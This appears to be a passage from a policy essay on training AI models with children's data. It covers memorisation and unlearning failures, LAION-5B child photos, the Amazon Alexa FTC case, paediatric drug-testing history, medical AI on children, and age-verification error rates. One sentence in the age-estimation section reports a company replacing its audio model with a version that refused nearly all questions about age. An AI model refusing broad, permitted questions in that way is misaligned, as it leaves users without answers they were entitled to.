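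The same work shows why a company can't easily prove that a model hasn't memorised private text. Failure to extract a passage is no evidence that the model hasn't memorised it. In a test on books, Cooper and colleagues could support the claim that a model had memorised some passages it would produce only about once in 10<sup>27</sup> attempts. Nobody could extract such a passage by asking repeatedly, so the practical risk from it is tiny. None of these experiments used children's conversations. They support the premise that models can memorise private text, but the chance of anyone recovering a particular child's words is unknown and, for most messages, probably low.

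### Whether a model can forget

If a parent asks to have a child's data removed after a model has been trained on it, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without that data, which is very expensive for a large model. Researchers have developed an alternative called "unlearning", which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

Many of these unlearning methods fail when a company compresses the model through quantisation, which means rounding the numbers that make up the model. Companies routinely do this to make models cheaper to run. If unlearning moves a number from 0.51 to 0.54 and the company then rounds to the nearest tenth, the result is 0.5 either way and the change is lost. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that rounding brought back more than 80% of the removed knowledge in some settings. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites an earlier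 study with a figure of up to 83%, and notes that researchers still usually test unlearning before compression, when the problem doesn't show.

*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) compared seven methods of making a fairly small open model forget content. Mild compression, to 8 bits per number, did no harm, but 4-bit compression restored forgotten content. No single method removed the content thoroughly, kept the model useful and also withstood 4-bit compression.

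Newer methods do better. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery of the removed information after 4-bit compression, though the model became somewhat less useful. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also reports that its method withstands compression. On books, scores for remembering the removed text were no higher after compression, but on news articles, the score for remembered knowledge rose from about 19 to 29. Both papers tested their own methods, and they used standard test material rather than private conversations.

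The claim that models cannot reliably be made to forget is therefore fair in 2026, although that may change. It also supports exclusion more strongly than the evidence on memorisation does. A company that has trained on a child's conversation can't firmly assure the parent that no trace of it remains in the model, whereas a company that never used the conversation can.

### Children's photographs in LAION-5B

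The best-documented cases of AI training data exposing children involve photographs. LAION-5B is a public list of about 5.85 billion links to captioned images, which the German non-profit LAION gathered from the web. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In June 2024 Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 photographs of children from at least ten Brazilian states in the dataset, and a month later it reported finding 190 of Australian children.

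Some captions or web addresses gave the children's names, and in many cases a viewer could work out where and when the picture was taken. Families had posted many of the photographs on personal blogs or little-watched video channels, where they could reasonably have expected few strangers to see them. The researcher had examined fewer than 6,000 images, less than 0.0001% of the dataset. She was presumably looking for such pictures, so her count of 360 can't be scaled up to the whole dataset, but the true number is almost certainly far larger.

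LAION confirmed the findings and agreed to remove the photographs. It also argued that the best protection was for children and their guardians to take such pictures off the internet. It had already withdrawn the dataset in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse images, and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Cleaning the dataset could not change copies that people had already downloaded or models that developers had already trained.

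This supports the premise about exposure, but it is weaker support for S. 4199, because the photographs were public and had been scraped, and the bill does not cover most public information. Anyone could open the links to the photographs without extracting them from a model. A rule aimed at chatbot conversations would have done little to protect these children.

An image generator that has learned what children look like can also help someone make a sexual deepfake of a girl who was never in the dataset. That is a reason to keep children's pictures out of training even if the model memorises none of them. This argument is weaker for text, because a model that has learned how ten-year-olds write might help an adult pose as one, but it might also explain fractions to them better.

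### Who bears the risk and who gains

EPIC's *Children’s Privacy* describes the digital world as "too complex for adults—let alone minors—to fully understand". This is a strong argument against relying on a child's agreement, but taken literally, it is almost as strong against relying on an adult's, so it doesn't by itself justify a special rule for minors.

Children differ from adults mainly in how long they may have to live with a disclosure, which for a nine-year-old could be seventy years or more. A model trained on that disclosure is unlikely to last that long. Ahmed and colleagues noticed in November 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had already disappeared from Anthropic's chatbot. The lasting risks come from stored conversations, which a company can reuse for each new model, and from models that people can download and keep. Strict deletion rules would address much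 of the first risk but none of the second, so the case for excluding minors' data is stronger for a developer that publishes its models than for one that keeps them on its own servers.

The claim that companies take most of the gain is harder to assess. Companies certainly gain, and the child who supplied the data may have outgrown the product before a better version arrives. But later children benefit from a system that understands them, and nobody in this debate has measured how much. The argument therefore depends heavily on its last premise, that companies can get the same benefit by other means, such as restrictions on adult models or synthetic data. Even EPIC accepts the use of minors' data to find and fix safety problems, which implies that real data is sometimes needed.

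### The Alexa recordings

Amazon's Alexa is the clearest case of a conflict between the usefulness of children's data and the law on keeping it. Amazon began selling Alexa products for children, including a smart speaker, in May 2018. Parents created a profile with the child's name, birth date and gender, and more than 800,000 children under 13 had one. When a child spoke to the speaker, Amazon saved a recording and a transcript and linked both to the profile. By default it kept them indefinitely, even if the child had stopped using Alexa years before.

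The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), filed on the FTC's behalf, says that because children's speech patterns and accents differ from those of adults, recordings of children gave Amazon "a valuable data bank for training the Alexa algorithm to understand children". Amazon had said it kept the recordings to answer children's requests, let parents review them and improve speech recognition. The government replied that answering a request takes a few seconds, and that neither of the other purposes required keeping recordings forever.

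The complaint also alleges that Amazon misled parents about deletion. Until mid-2019, when a parent deleted a child's recording, Amazon erased the audio but kept the transcript and could keep using it to improve its products. The text disappeared from the parent's screen along with the play button, so a parent would naturally have thought both were gone. For about a year, some 30,000 employees also had access to Alexa users' recordings, and roughly half of them had no business need for it. This access exposed children whose recordings Amazon held more immediately than anything a stranger might have extracted from a model.

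Amazon denied breaking the law and said it had obtained verifiable parental consent, told parents about its retention practices and discussed its approach with the FTC before launch. It settled without admitting the allegations, so no court decided whether they were true.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) requires Amazon to delete a child's information when a parent asks, or when the child's profile has been inactive for 18 months, unless the parent wants to keep it. Once Amazon has processed a deletion, it may not use that information to create or improve a model. Under the settlement, Amazon also paid a $25 million penalty, or about $31 for each child with a profile.

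Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in the FTC's announcement that COPPA doesn't let companies keep children's data forever for any reason, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". In a statement that Khan and Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter joined, Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya wrote that with the arrival of large language models, the rest of the industry, like Amazon, was racing to get data to refine its models. "Machine learning is no excuse to break the law," he added, in a passage that Khan quoted when the FTC amended the COPPA rule in 2025.

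### Was the training itself the wrong?

The law does not seem to prohibit training on children's speech in itself. The COPPA count in the complaint against Amazon alleges that the company kept recordings too long, failed to tell parents the full truth about deletion, and failed to delete transcripts on request. It does not list training as a violation. Amazon said it kept recordings partly to improve Alexa, and the government objected that this didn't require *indefinite* retention, which leaves room for retention that ends. The FTC's guidance to businesses on the case warns them not to feed customers' data to algorithms "secretly".

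The treatment of existing models fits this reading. Under the order, the ban on reusing deleted data does not limit Amazon's use of models it had already built. Kurbo's owner did have to destroy its algorithms, but it was accused of collecting the data without parental consent. The difference may reflect a view that companies can keep models built on properly collected data, or it may just be what Amazon's lawyers negotiated.

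Supporters of exclusion can still argue from the case that Amazon was tempted to keep the data because it was valuable for training, and that a rule allowing training would not remove that temptation. Outsiders can seldom see what a company does with its stored data, and this problem came to light through a government investigation that took almost four years to reach court. A flat ban on training would give companies less reason to keep the data. The argument is serious, but the complaint doesn't establish Amazon's motive. Amazon also repeatedly failed to delete users' location data after discovering the fault, which looks at least partly like bad engineering.

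Amazon could have run the same project lawfully. It would have told parents plainly that it wanted to train on their children's speech, obtained their consent, and set a date for deleting each recording. It would have deleted transcripts together with the audio and let only the relevant engineers hear the recordings. Tessa Gorman, the acting US attorney in Seattle, expressed a similar view in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, saying that keeping the recordings "needs to be the parent's choice". If only one parent in ten had agreed, Amazon would still have had the speech of about 80,000 children.

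Amazon's present policy has some of these features. Its *Children's Privacy Disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses children's information to "provide and improve" its products if a parent gives permission, and that it does not store the child's voice recordings without permission. But the disclosure doesn't explicitly mention training models and gives no fixed period for deletion. It also describes a single permission for both providing and improving products, as COPPA allows, and warns that some services may stop working if the parent withdraws it.

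## The case for including children, and what medicine learned from leaving them out

Amazon valued children's recordings because children don't speak like adults, and people who oppose excluding children start from the same observation. If a company keeps children's data out of a model and children use it anyway, they become its first testers, and nobody records the results. On this view, exclusion mostly shifts risk from the children whose data the company would have used to a larger number who use a product that nobody has checked on children.

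Some invented figures show how the argument works. Suppose a chatbot has a million young users and gives 1,000 of them a harmful answer because it misreads children. The company could prevent this by studying the conversations of 1,000 children, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of having something private leak. The expected number of leaks is 0.1, so excluding children looks like the worse choice. If the company instead needs the conversations of all million users, the expected number of leaks is 100, and using them is worthwhile only if a leak is less than ten times as bad as a harmful answer.

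The argument is therefore much stronger for small studies than for collecting children's data wholesale. It also assumes that children will keep using the chatbot. Someone who favours exclusion can reply that companies shouldn't offer children an untested chatbot.

### Children's rights

The 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member state except the United States has ratified, supports arguments both for and against including children's data. Article 16 protects children from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy. Article 12 gives any child who can form a view the right to express it in matters that affect them, and to have it given weight according to their age and maturity. Other articles cover health care, education and access to information. Advocates of inclusion read these articles together as a right to benefit from the technology that such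 services increasingly use, though the Convention doesn't explicitly include that right.

In General Comment No. 25, published in 2021, the committee that monitors the Convention asks governments to make sure that companies engage with children, with suitable safeguards, when they develop digital products. The committee also says that any interference with a child's privacy should be lawful and proportionate, and should involve as little data as possible.

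Article 12 is a good basis for asking children what they think of a chatbot and for testing it with them, but a weak one for training on their conversations. A child who asks about fractions isn't expressing a view on how chatbots should behave, so a company that trains on the question has not heard the child in the sense Article 12 intends.

Children themselves seem to care about both privacy and accuracy. In the focus groups in *Children and adolescents' views on artificial intelligence in pediatric healthcare*, participants worried mainly about data privacy and wrong diagnoses. They accepted AI as a support for doctors but wanted a professional to review its output. Excluding children's data helps protect their privacy but may make wrong diagnoses more likely.

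### Therapeutic orphans

Paediatricians make a more practical version of the argument, because something similar happened with drugs. In *Will artificial intelligence widen the therapeutic gap between children and adults?*, Nagy, Sisk and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to a 1962 US law passed after several drug disasters, including those involving a sulfonamide elixir and thalidomide. The elixir contained a solvent that also poisoned adults, and thalidomide did its damage before birth, so neither is a clean example of a drug that was safe for adults and dangerous for children. The law required companies that had not properly studied a drug in children to put a warning on the package restricting or discouraging its use in them.

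Congress meant the warnings to protect children. But many doctors became reluctant to give children the drugs, and companies had little reason to run the studies needed to remove the warnings. Even a good result would add few customers, and a bad one could hurt sales to adults. In 1968 the physician Harry Shirkey called children "therapeutic orphans".

Sick children still needed treatment, so doctors often prescribed off-label, which means outside the uses and ages that the regulator has approved. This is legal and sometimes the best option. But *Pharmaceutical research in paediatric populations and the new EU Paediatric Legislation* points out that it puts children at risk of doses that are too high or too low, and of harm that appears only years later. Doctors also learn little from it, because one doctor's guess about one child seldom becomes evidence that others can use.

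The practice was normal for decades. *Current Status of Pediatric Labeling in China and the near Future Efforts* cites a 1975 survey that found adequate information about children on only 22% of American drug labels. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that before 1997, more than 80% of approved drugs had no labelling specific to children.

Doctors can't solve the problem by scaling the adult dose down to a child's weight. In the 1950s some newborns died after treatment with the antibiotic chloramphenicol, because their immature livers could not clear it and it built up in their blood. Scaling by weight can also give children too little of a drug. *Paediatric Rheumatology Fails to Meet Current Benchmarks* describes studies of etodolac, an anti-inflammatory drug that doctors used for childhood arthritis, which showed that children aged 6 to 16 needed about twice the lower adult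 dose per kilogram of body weight. Scaling down the adult dose would have left those children in pain.

### Rewards and mandates

American regulators began with a mild 1994 rule that required manufacturers to review their existing data and add information about children to the label if the data supported it. *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations* reports that few well-designed studies followed.

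In 1997 Congress gave companies that carried out paediatric studies at the FDA's request six extra months in which competitors could not sell copies of the drug. For a best-selling adult drug, this could be worth far more than the studies cost. The FDA then tried to make studies compulsory, but opponents challenged its rule in court and won, as *Drugs for neglected tropical diseases* recounts. The Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act of 2002 renewed the incentive, and the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 gave the FDA the power to require studies.

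FDA slides describe the 2003 law as mandatory and without reward, but it applies only to the disease for which the company is seeking approval. If a drug for an adult disease might also treat a different disease in children, the FDA can't require a study under that law, but it can request one under the 2002 law and offer the extra six months. Congress closed part of this gap in 2017. *Reflections on the regulatory field covering the development of paediatric medicinal products* explains that companies must now study certain adult cancer drugs in children if the drugs' molecular targets also matter in a childhood cancer.

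The laws changed many labels. *Extemporaneous Formulations for Pediatric Patients* counts 768 products with new paediatric labelling between 2002 and 2019, of which 63% came under the mandate, 21% under the reward and 16% under both. This suggests that the mandate did more than the reward, although the comparison isn't entirely fair because the mandate applies to new drugs by default, while companies can ignore the reward. The FDA has since announced the thousandth labelling change. Its page on *Pediatric Labeling Changes* notes that one product can have several changes, so the number of distinct medicines is probably smaller. In *Pediatric information added to labeling of 76 drugs, biologics in 2024* (2025), the FDA reported new paediatric information on the labels of another 51 drugs and 25 biologics, which are medicines made from living organisms.

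The European Union combined the two approaches in a regulation that took effect in 2007. A company must agree a paediatric investigation plan with the regulator, and can earn longer market protection by completing it. By 2016 the EU had granted more than 260 new authorisations for children. The extra protection delays cheaper copies, so patients and insurers pay part of the cost. It also doesn't help with old drugs that have no protection left to extend. Largely for this reason, only about a third of the drugs on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines for children come in a form suited to a child's age.

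Compulsory studies are also slow. Among new drugs with required paediatric studies due by the end of 2024, about 55% had the results on their labels. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* explains that companies must add the results whether or not they are favourable. But an approval for children took 5.7 years on average to reach the label, and a finding that the drug was unsafe or ineffective in children took 8.3, so doctors waited longer for evidence against prescribing a drug than for evidence supporting it.

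### When adult results can stand in for children's

Drug regulators let companies rely on some adult evidence instead of repeating every trial in children, an approach called paediatric extrapolation. Under the 1994 rule, a company could use adult evidence that a drug works, but only if the disease took a similar course in children and they responded similarly to the drug. The company still needed studies of how children absorb and clear the drug, how it affects them and whether it is safe for them.

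For example, if the same bacterium causes the same infection in a child and an adult, an antibiotic that kills it in the adult will very likely kill it in the child. The company can therefore skip a large trial of whether the drug works in children. It still needs a dosing study, because children may clear the drug at a different speed, and it must watch for side effects that adults don't have, such as effects on growing bones or teeth.

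In 2024, regulators adopted an international guideline called ICH E11A. Under it, the less alike children and adults are, or the less anyone knows about how they differ, the more evidence a drug company must collect from children.

The principle transfers fairly well to AI. A developer could ask which of a model's abilities should work the same way for a child, and test the others on children. Spelling correction probably works the same way, but judging whether a user is joking about self-harm may not. But there are no agreed criteria for deciding which abilities do, and a developer has an obvious interest in concluding that they all do.

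### How much medical AI has been tested on children

The closest evidence on AI comes from AI medical devices, most of which are programs that read scans. *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Brewster, Nagy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 876 AI devices that the FDA listed as authorised between November 1995 and March 2024. Two researchers independently read each device's approval documents. The labels of 149 devices (17%) mentioned use in children, 292 (33%) explicitly limited use to adults, and 435 (50%) did neither.

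A label for children was weak evidence that a device had been tested on children. Of the 149 devices, 28 had reported tests that included children, 22 had reported tests on adults only, and 99 had too little information to tell. Some of the 99 may have been tested well, since manufacturers don't have to publish the ages of test patients. These figures cover validation, meaning tests of the finished program. Boston Children's Hospital's *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven't been tested in children* describes the same result as one in five devices having children's data built into their algorithms, but the review did not measure that.

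*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower figure. Of the 952 devices on its list, only 42, or 4.4%, had labels that named specific ages under 18. The gap comes mostly from which labels are counted. Another 102 devices had labels for "all ages" or something similar, and including them raises the share to 15%, close to the earlier count. None of the 102 listed a registered clinical trial. Only five devices were exclusively for children, and the earliest dates from 2020.

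Registered trials have a similar gap. Nagy and colleagues searched a US trial registry in August 2023 and found 1,426 completed or recruiting trials that mentioned AI or machine learning. Children were eligible for 281 of them (20%), and 58 (4%) were for children only. The share that enrolled children must be lower, because the 281 include trials on prostate cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

### What happens when adult programs meet children

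*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found 20 studies that had run a program trained on adults on children's scans without changing it. In 18 of them, the program did worse on children. One deep-learning system found 95.5% of lung nodules in adults but 53.1% in children. A method for tracing the edges of the lungs fell from 95.4% accuracy in adults to 36.8% in children under two. Results generally improved with the children's age. Most of the studies used small or selective groups of patients, so the size of the drop is less certain than its direction.

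*Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a failure can arise. A young child's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's. The researchers trained programs to recognise an enlarged heart using X-rays mostly of adults, then ran them on X-rays of healthy children up to the age of ten. The younger the child, the more often the programs wrongly reported a heart problem. They had learned a rule that is correct for adults, and the training data didn't show that the rule changes with age.

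The best-known case is a program built by researchers at Duke University that decides from ultrasound images whether a lump in the thyroid gland needs a biopsy. *Management of Thyroid Nodules Seen on US Images* (2019) reports that it flagged 13 of 15 cancers (a sensitivity of 87%) and correctly cleared 44 of 84 harmless lumps (a specificity of 52%). *Thyroid Nodules on Ultrasound in Children and Young Adults* (2022) reports that the program still caught 87.5% of cancers in a test on 139 patients aged 21 or under. But it cleared only 36% of harmless lumps, so about 53 of the 83 patients without cancer would have had a false alarm.

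Compared with doctors' results, the 36% is less clearly the failure that people often call it. Radiologists who judged the same images by overall impression cleared 80% of harmless lumps but caught only 58% of cancers. A program that misses fewer cancers but leads to more needle biopsies might be a reasonable choice for a child, and the researchers thought it could have a use. The patients' median age was 17.5, so the test is weak evidence about young children. The adult test was also small, so the true drop in specificity could be modest. The case mainly shows that nobody could have known how the program would perform in young patients without testing it on them.

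A program trained on adults sometimes works well on children. Jaeckle, Gillett and colleagues (2026), in *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis*, trained a program on biopsies from 8,421 adults to detect coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. They then tested it on 708 children from two hospitals that had supplied no training data. It ranked diseased samples above healthy ones almost as well in children as in adults (98.8% against 99.1%). With a yes-or-no cutoff, it missed about a fifth of the children with the disease, compared with a tenth of the adults with it. But it had rated every missed case as uncertain, and it made no errors on the two-thirds of children for whom it was most confident. Several of the researchers own shares in the company Lyzeum, but the test used consecutive patients and thresholds set in advance, which makes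 flattering results harder to produce.

Coeliac disease apparently looks much the same under a microscope at any age, and drug regulators look for this kind of similarity before they extrapolate from adults to children. Jaeckle and colleagues conclude that developers might train models on samples from adults and save the scarce samples from children for testing. This matters for privacy law because testing usually needs far fewer children than training does, and leaves none of their data in the model.

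Even when programs built for adults fail on children, fixing them may take little data. Laborie and colleagues describe a commercial chest X-ray program that was 87.5% accurate in children. Its accuracy rose to 96.9% when researchers ignored its findings on heart size and stopped using it on children under two. They didn't retrain the program, but they needed children's X-rays to find its errors. In another study, researchers retrained a brain-scan program on adults' images and images from only 30 young children. This improved its results on children without making it worse for adults.

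### Rules for using children's data

Researchers who want children included have also proposed limits. *Recommendations for the use of pediatric data in artificial intelligence* (Muralidharan, Burgart and colleagues, 2023) sets out a framework for medical research called ACCEPT-AI, which stands for age, communication, consent and assent, equity, protection of data, and technological considerations.

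Much of it is about keeping track of age. Researchers should record each child's age and, where possible, stage of development. They should state whether they trained and tested on adults, children or both, and give a reason for any mixture. In one worked case, a researcher builds a tool for adults from a set of chest X-rays with no ages attached. The children's images in the set may make the tool worse for adults, but without the ages nobody can check whether they do. Erdman and colleagues found that ages do go missing in practice. Of the 16 public datasets that repackaged older ones, half left out patients' ages that their sources had recorded.

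ACCEPT-AI also says that researchers should use children's data only when the technology meets a clear need of children. If this rule applied to chatbots, a company could train a maths tutor on pupils' questions, but probably not a general office assistant.

Under ACCEPT-AI, researchers should tell families at the start whether they can withdraw the data later. That means being honest about how hard it is to remove the data's influence from a trained model, but it doesn't make removal any easier. The framework is also voluntary, and when it was published it had not been through the formal process medical experts use to agree on guidelines. *Pediatric Cardiology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a recent review, still presents it as one possible approach.

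### How far the comparison holds

A paediatric drug trial has a written question, a fixed number of participants and an end date. An ethics board approves it, and investigators watch for harm and can stop the trial early. Chatbot logs have none of these limits or safeguards. They grow as long as children keep typing, they cover whatever the children bring up, and the company can reuse them for purposes it hasn't thought of yet. Medicine's experience of excluding children from trials is a strong argument for studying them under supervision, but a much weaker one for letting a company keep its young users' conversations.

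Supervised studies of chatbots would be quite feasible. The PRISM dataset described earlier drew on only 1,500 adults, and a version with teenagers could use prepared topics instead of private conversations. A law that copied medicine more closely would exempt such studies from any ban on training if an ethics board approved them.

Under drug law, regulators consider both whether a drug is safe for children and whether it works for them. The exception in S. 4199, the Senate bill, covers only safety. A drug regulator under the same limit could learn that a medicine was harmless without learning that the dose was too low, as it was with etodolac.

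The reasons for the shortage of data differ too. Erdman and colleagues found that children make up less than 1% of patients in public imaging datasets that give ages, against about 4% of scans performed in a group of American health systems. Privacy is part of the reason, since stricter access rules kept most of one archive's childhood cancer datasets out of that count. But relaxing those rules would leave other causes in place. Children are ill less often, doctors avoid exposing them to radiation, and many childhood diseases are rare. Nagy and colleagues add that developers prefer large markets, and the United States has more than 234,000 new cases of adult lung cancer a year but about 700 of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer.

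Most older children already use chatbots, and the companies hold the conversations. A legal ban could therefore be the main reason a developer lacks usable data on children, which is seldom the case in medicine. This makes the drug laws a poor guide to what would happen if lawmakers relaxed a ban. Companies would not need a six-month reward to use data they already have, though they might need one to run careful tests.

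A sick child often needs a drug, and going without can be worse than taking an untested one. Few children need a chatbot that much, so keeping them off it until someone has tested it is more realistic than it was for antibiotics. It is also harder to tell when a chatbot has failed. A biopsy can confirm whether the thyroid program was right, but there is no equivalent test for whether a 12-year-old got good advice about a friend. When Zapotoczny and colleagues wrote, the FDA had not authorised any device based on a large language model, so the evidence on medical AI comes from much narrower programs.

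Many researchers want device makers to state whether they tested a product on children. In Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the label*, three specialists in paediatric devices support the idea but expect that, without help with the cost of testing, many companies would just print "not indicated for pediatric use". Doctors would then keep using the devices off-label in children, much as they did with drugs after 1962. Chatbot companies have a similar option under California's SB 1119, which lets an operator exclude children instead of meeting the law's requirements for them. Children who get past the age check would be using a product that its maker had even less reason to test on them.

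## The case for one privacy rule for all ages

A law that protects only children depends on companies knowing which users are children. Some critics think this makes such laws self-defeating, because identifying children requires companies to collect information about every user. These critics prefer rules that don't require checking everyone's age, but they disagree about how strict those rules should be.

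### EFF, ITIF and the industry groups

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties organisation, wants strong privacy for everyone. Daly (2026), in *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox*, argues on EFF's behalf that companies will respond to the Senate bill S. 4199 by adding age gates, and that giving all users the same protection would make those gates unnecessary. EFF supports limits on training, and Daly approves of the bill's restrictions on using chat logs but wants them to cover adults too.

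In a letter to the Senate committee, EFF (2026) adds that identity documents, face scans and bank records can be stolen once people hand them over, and that several age-verification providers have already had breaches. EFF also objects to the bill's safety exception. It expects companies to collect more data from teenagers to prevent "harm to users", a term the bill doesn't define.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, also opposes age checks for all users but wants much lighter regulation. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) proposes an optional "child flag" that parents could set on a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block children from that content. Ambrose opposes bans on targeted advertising and legal limits on time spent with chatbots,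 and does not propose a limit on training.

EFF and ITIF also disagree about the role of parents. Ambrose calls the CHATBOT Act, another Senate bill, flawed but praises it for letting parents adjust a child's settings. EFF wants senators to reject it, partly because it would require companies to offer parents a full record of a teenager's conversations.

Industry groups mostly want narrower duties. In April the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) and four other trade associations opposed SB 1119, California's chatbot law, unless legislators amended it. They welcomed its use of an existing age signal, but complained that a bill about children's safety seemed to create duties towards adults, which is nearly the opposite of EFF's complaint. They also objected that the draft restricted how companies used any child's personal information, wherever they got it. The enacted law covers only information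 gathered through the chatbot, so legislators seem to have accepted that objection.

### How companies establish age

Companies have four main ways to establish a user's age, and each requires different information. The least intrusive is a signal from the device. Someone enters an age when setting up a phone, and the phone sends each app the user's age bracket. Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* points out that a child can use another phone or persuade a parent to enter a false age.

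Identity documents are more reliable, but Transformer reports that 2.6 million Americans have no government ID and 34.5 million have none that is up to date. These people are disproportionately young or people of colour. Cryptographic methods can prove that someone is over 18 without revealing anything else. Alexis Hancock of EFF told Transformer that she would prefer these methods but that no rules stop the checker from recording in a profile when a person turns 18.

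A company can also estimate age from a face, or predict it from behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company looks at the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. An adult mistaken for a minor can correct this by sending a selfie or ID to another company, Persona, which deletes it within seven days. Most adults presumably never have to do this, so the system is less intrusive than the universal ID checks EFF fears. But OpenAI still has to analyse adults' behaviour to find the teenagers.

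SB 1119 lets an operator choose between determining each user's age and giving everyone the protections meant for children. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains how the first option works. For apps, the operator relies mainly on the device's age signal, which puts the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. When there is no usable signal, as is often the case in a web browser, the operator must follow regulations that California's attorney general is due to finalise by the end of 2026. The proposed regulations allow facial age estimation, government ID and cryptographic proofs. They do not allow a user's own statement of age, although the device signal may be based on one.

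Senator Padilla's office, which sponsored the law, calls the device signal "privacy protective". That is fair compared with an ID check, but the signal is only as accurate as the age someone entered.

Giving everyone the children's protections would extend the limits on using conversations to adults, much as EFF proposes, but it would also bring in restrictions that have little to do with privacy. The text on GovBuddy includes a default limit of two hours a day and a duty to take reasonable measures against simulated romantic interest. The operator can lift the time limit only for someone it actually knows is not a child. A company that chose this option to avoid checking ages would still have to check the age of any adult who wanted more than two hours a day. Most large operators will probably check ages from the start.

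### How often the checks are wrong

An age check can miss a minor or wrongly flag an adult, and a company can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures both errors in software that estimates age from faces. In its "Challenge 25" test, people pass only if the software judges them to be at least 25. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the best algorithm in one round of results wrongly passed about 1.7% of the minors tested. That rate is low, but a service using this rule would have to ask most adults aged 18 to 24 for further proof.

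Age estimation software makes more errors when it has to separate children of similar ages, as it must to apply COPPA's limit of 13. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* describes one of the leading algorithms of October 2024. The algorithm correctly placed 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds in that age group, but it also placed 8.3% of 8- to 12-year-olds in the same group. Newer algorithms are probably more accurate.

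Vendors of age-estimation software often advertise its average error, which is a poor guide to mistakes at a legal age limit. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) describes software that was wrong by 2.94 years on average but rejected 21.4% of eligible people at an age limit of 60. Many were presumably just over 60, where a small error can change the result. The same problem would affect 18-year-olds. NIST (2026) runs its tests on visa, immigration, border and police photographs, so results may differ for selfies taken in poor light.

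Young children often talk to AI instead of typing, so speech is a natural way to check their age. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, played recordings of children under 13 to three general language models that accept audio. The models classed the children as over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses, and every model that answered classed some 5- to 11-year-olds as over 18. During the research, one company replaced its model with a version that refused nearly all questions about age. The models tested were not specialised age-checking products, but the result is a warning to developers who plan to rely on a chatbot alone to judge age.

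According to Sherwood News, The Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT's system for predicting age from behaviour mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. This is the best public figure for this method, but it dates from early 2026, and OpenAI may have improved the system since. It is less clear how many adults the system treats as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode, and OpenAI has said that it applies the under-18 version when it isn't confident of someone's age.

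### How the mistakes change the training data

These errors would affect training if the law barred companies from training on known minors' conversations. OpenAI currently handles training through a separate setting. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that parents can control it once they link their account to their child's.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 800 are adults and 200 are minors, and the company excludes everyone it believes to be a minor. Its age prediction misses 12% of minors, as ChatGPT's reportedly did, and flags 10% of adults, which is an invented figure. The result is:

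| | Stay in the training data | Drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 720 | 80 |
| Minors | 24 | 176 |
| Total | 744 | 256 |

Minors now make up about 3% of the people in the training data, down from 20%. The company treats the 24 minors who remain as adults, so it can't use their choices to learn what children need. Nearly a third of the people it removed were adults, whom the law did not require it to exclude.

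The company could make the system more cautious, so that it missed only 4% of minors but flagged 25% of adults. Then 8 minors would stay in the data and 200 adults would drop out. Companies would have an incentive to do this, because using a child's data could bring a fine, while losing an adult's data costs very little.

The adults who drop out would not be a random sample. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, warn that a system may mistake adults for minors because they mention school or family, or write emotionally. To make their test hard, they included adults preparing for university and professional exams, whose conversations share much of their vocabulary with schoolchildren's.

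Suppose that 100 of the 800 adults are studying school subjects, and the system flags 60 of them but only 20 of the other 700. It still flags 80 adults in total, but removing them reduces adult learners from one in eight of the adults in the data to one in eighteen. A model trained on the remaining conversations would learn less about explaining fractions to beginners of any age. The minors who stay in would be unusual too, since they are probably older or write more like adults. The system's mistakes therefore affect which adults and children the model learns from.

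Letting flagged adults prove their age would return some of them to the data, but not those who lack ID or refuse to show it. If parents set ITIF's child flag for half of the minors, the company would lose almost no adults, but 100 unlabeled minors would stay in the data.

### Would equal protection remove the tilt towards adults?

EFF argues for equal protection on privacy grounds and doesn't claim it would make models fit children better. Someone worried about models' tilt toward adults might still hope it would, since under one rule for everyone, companies could no longer learn from adults' conversations while ignoring children's.

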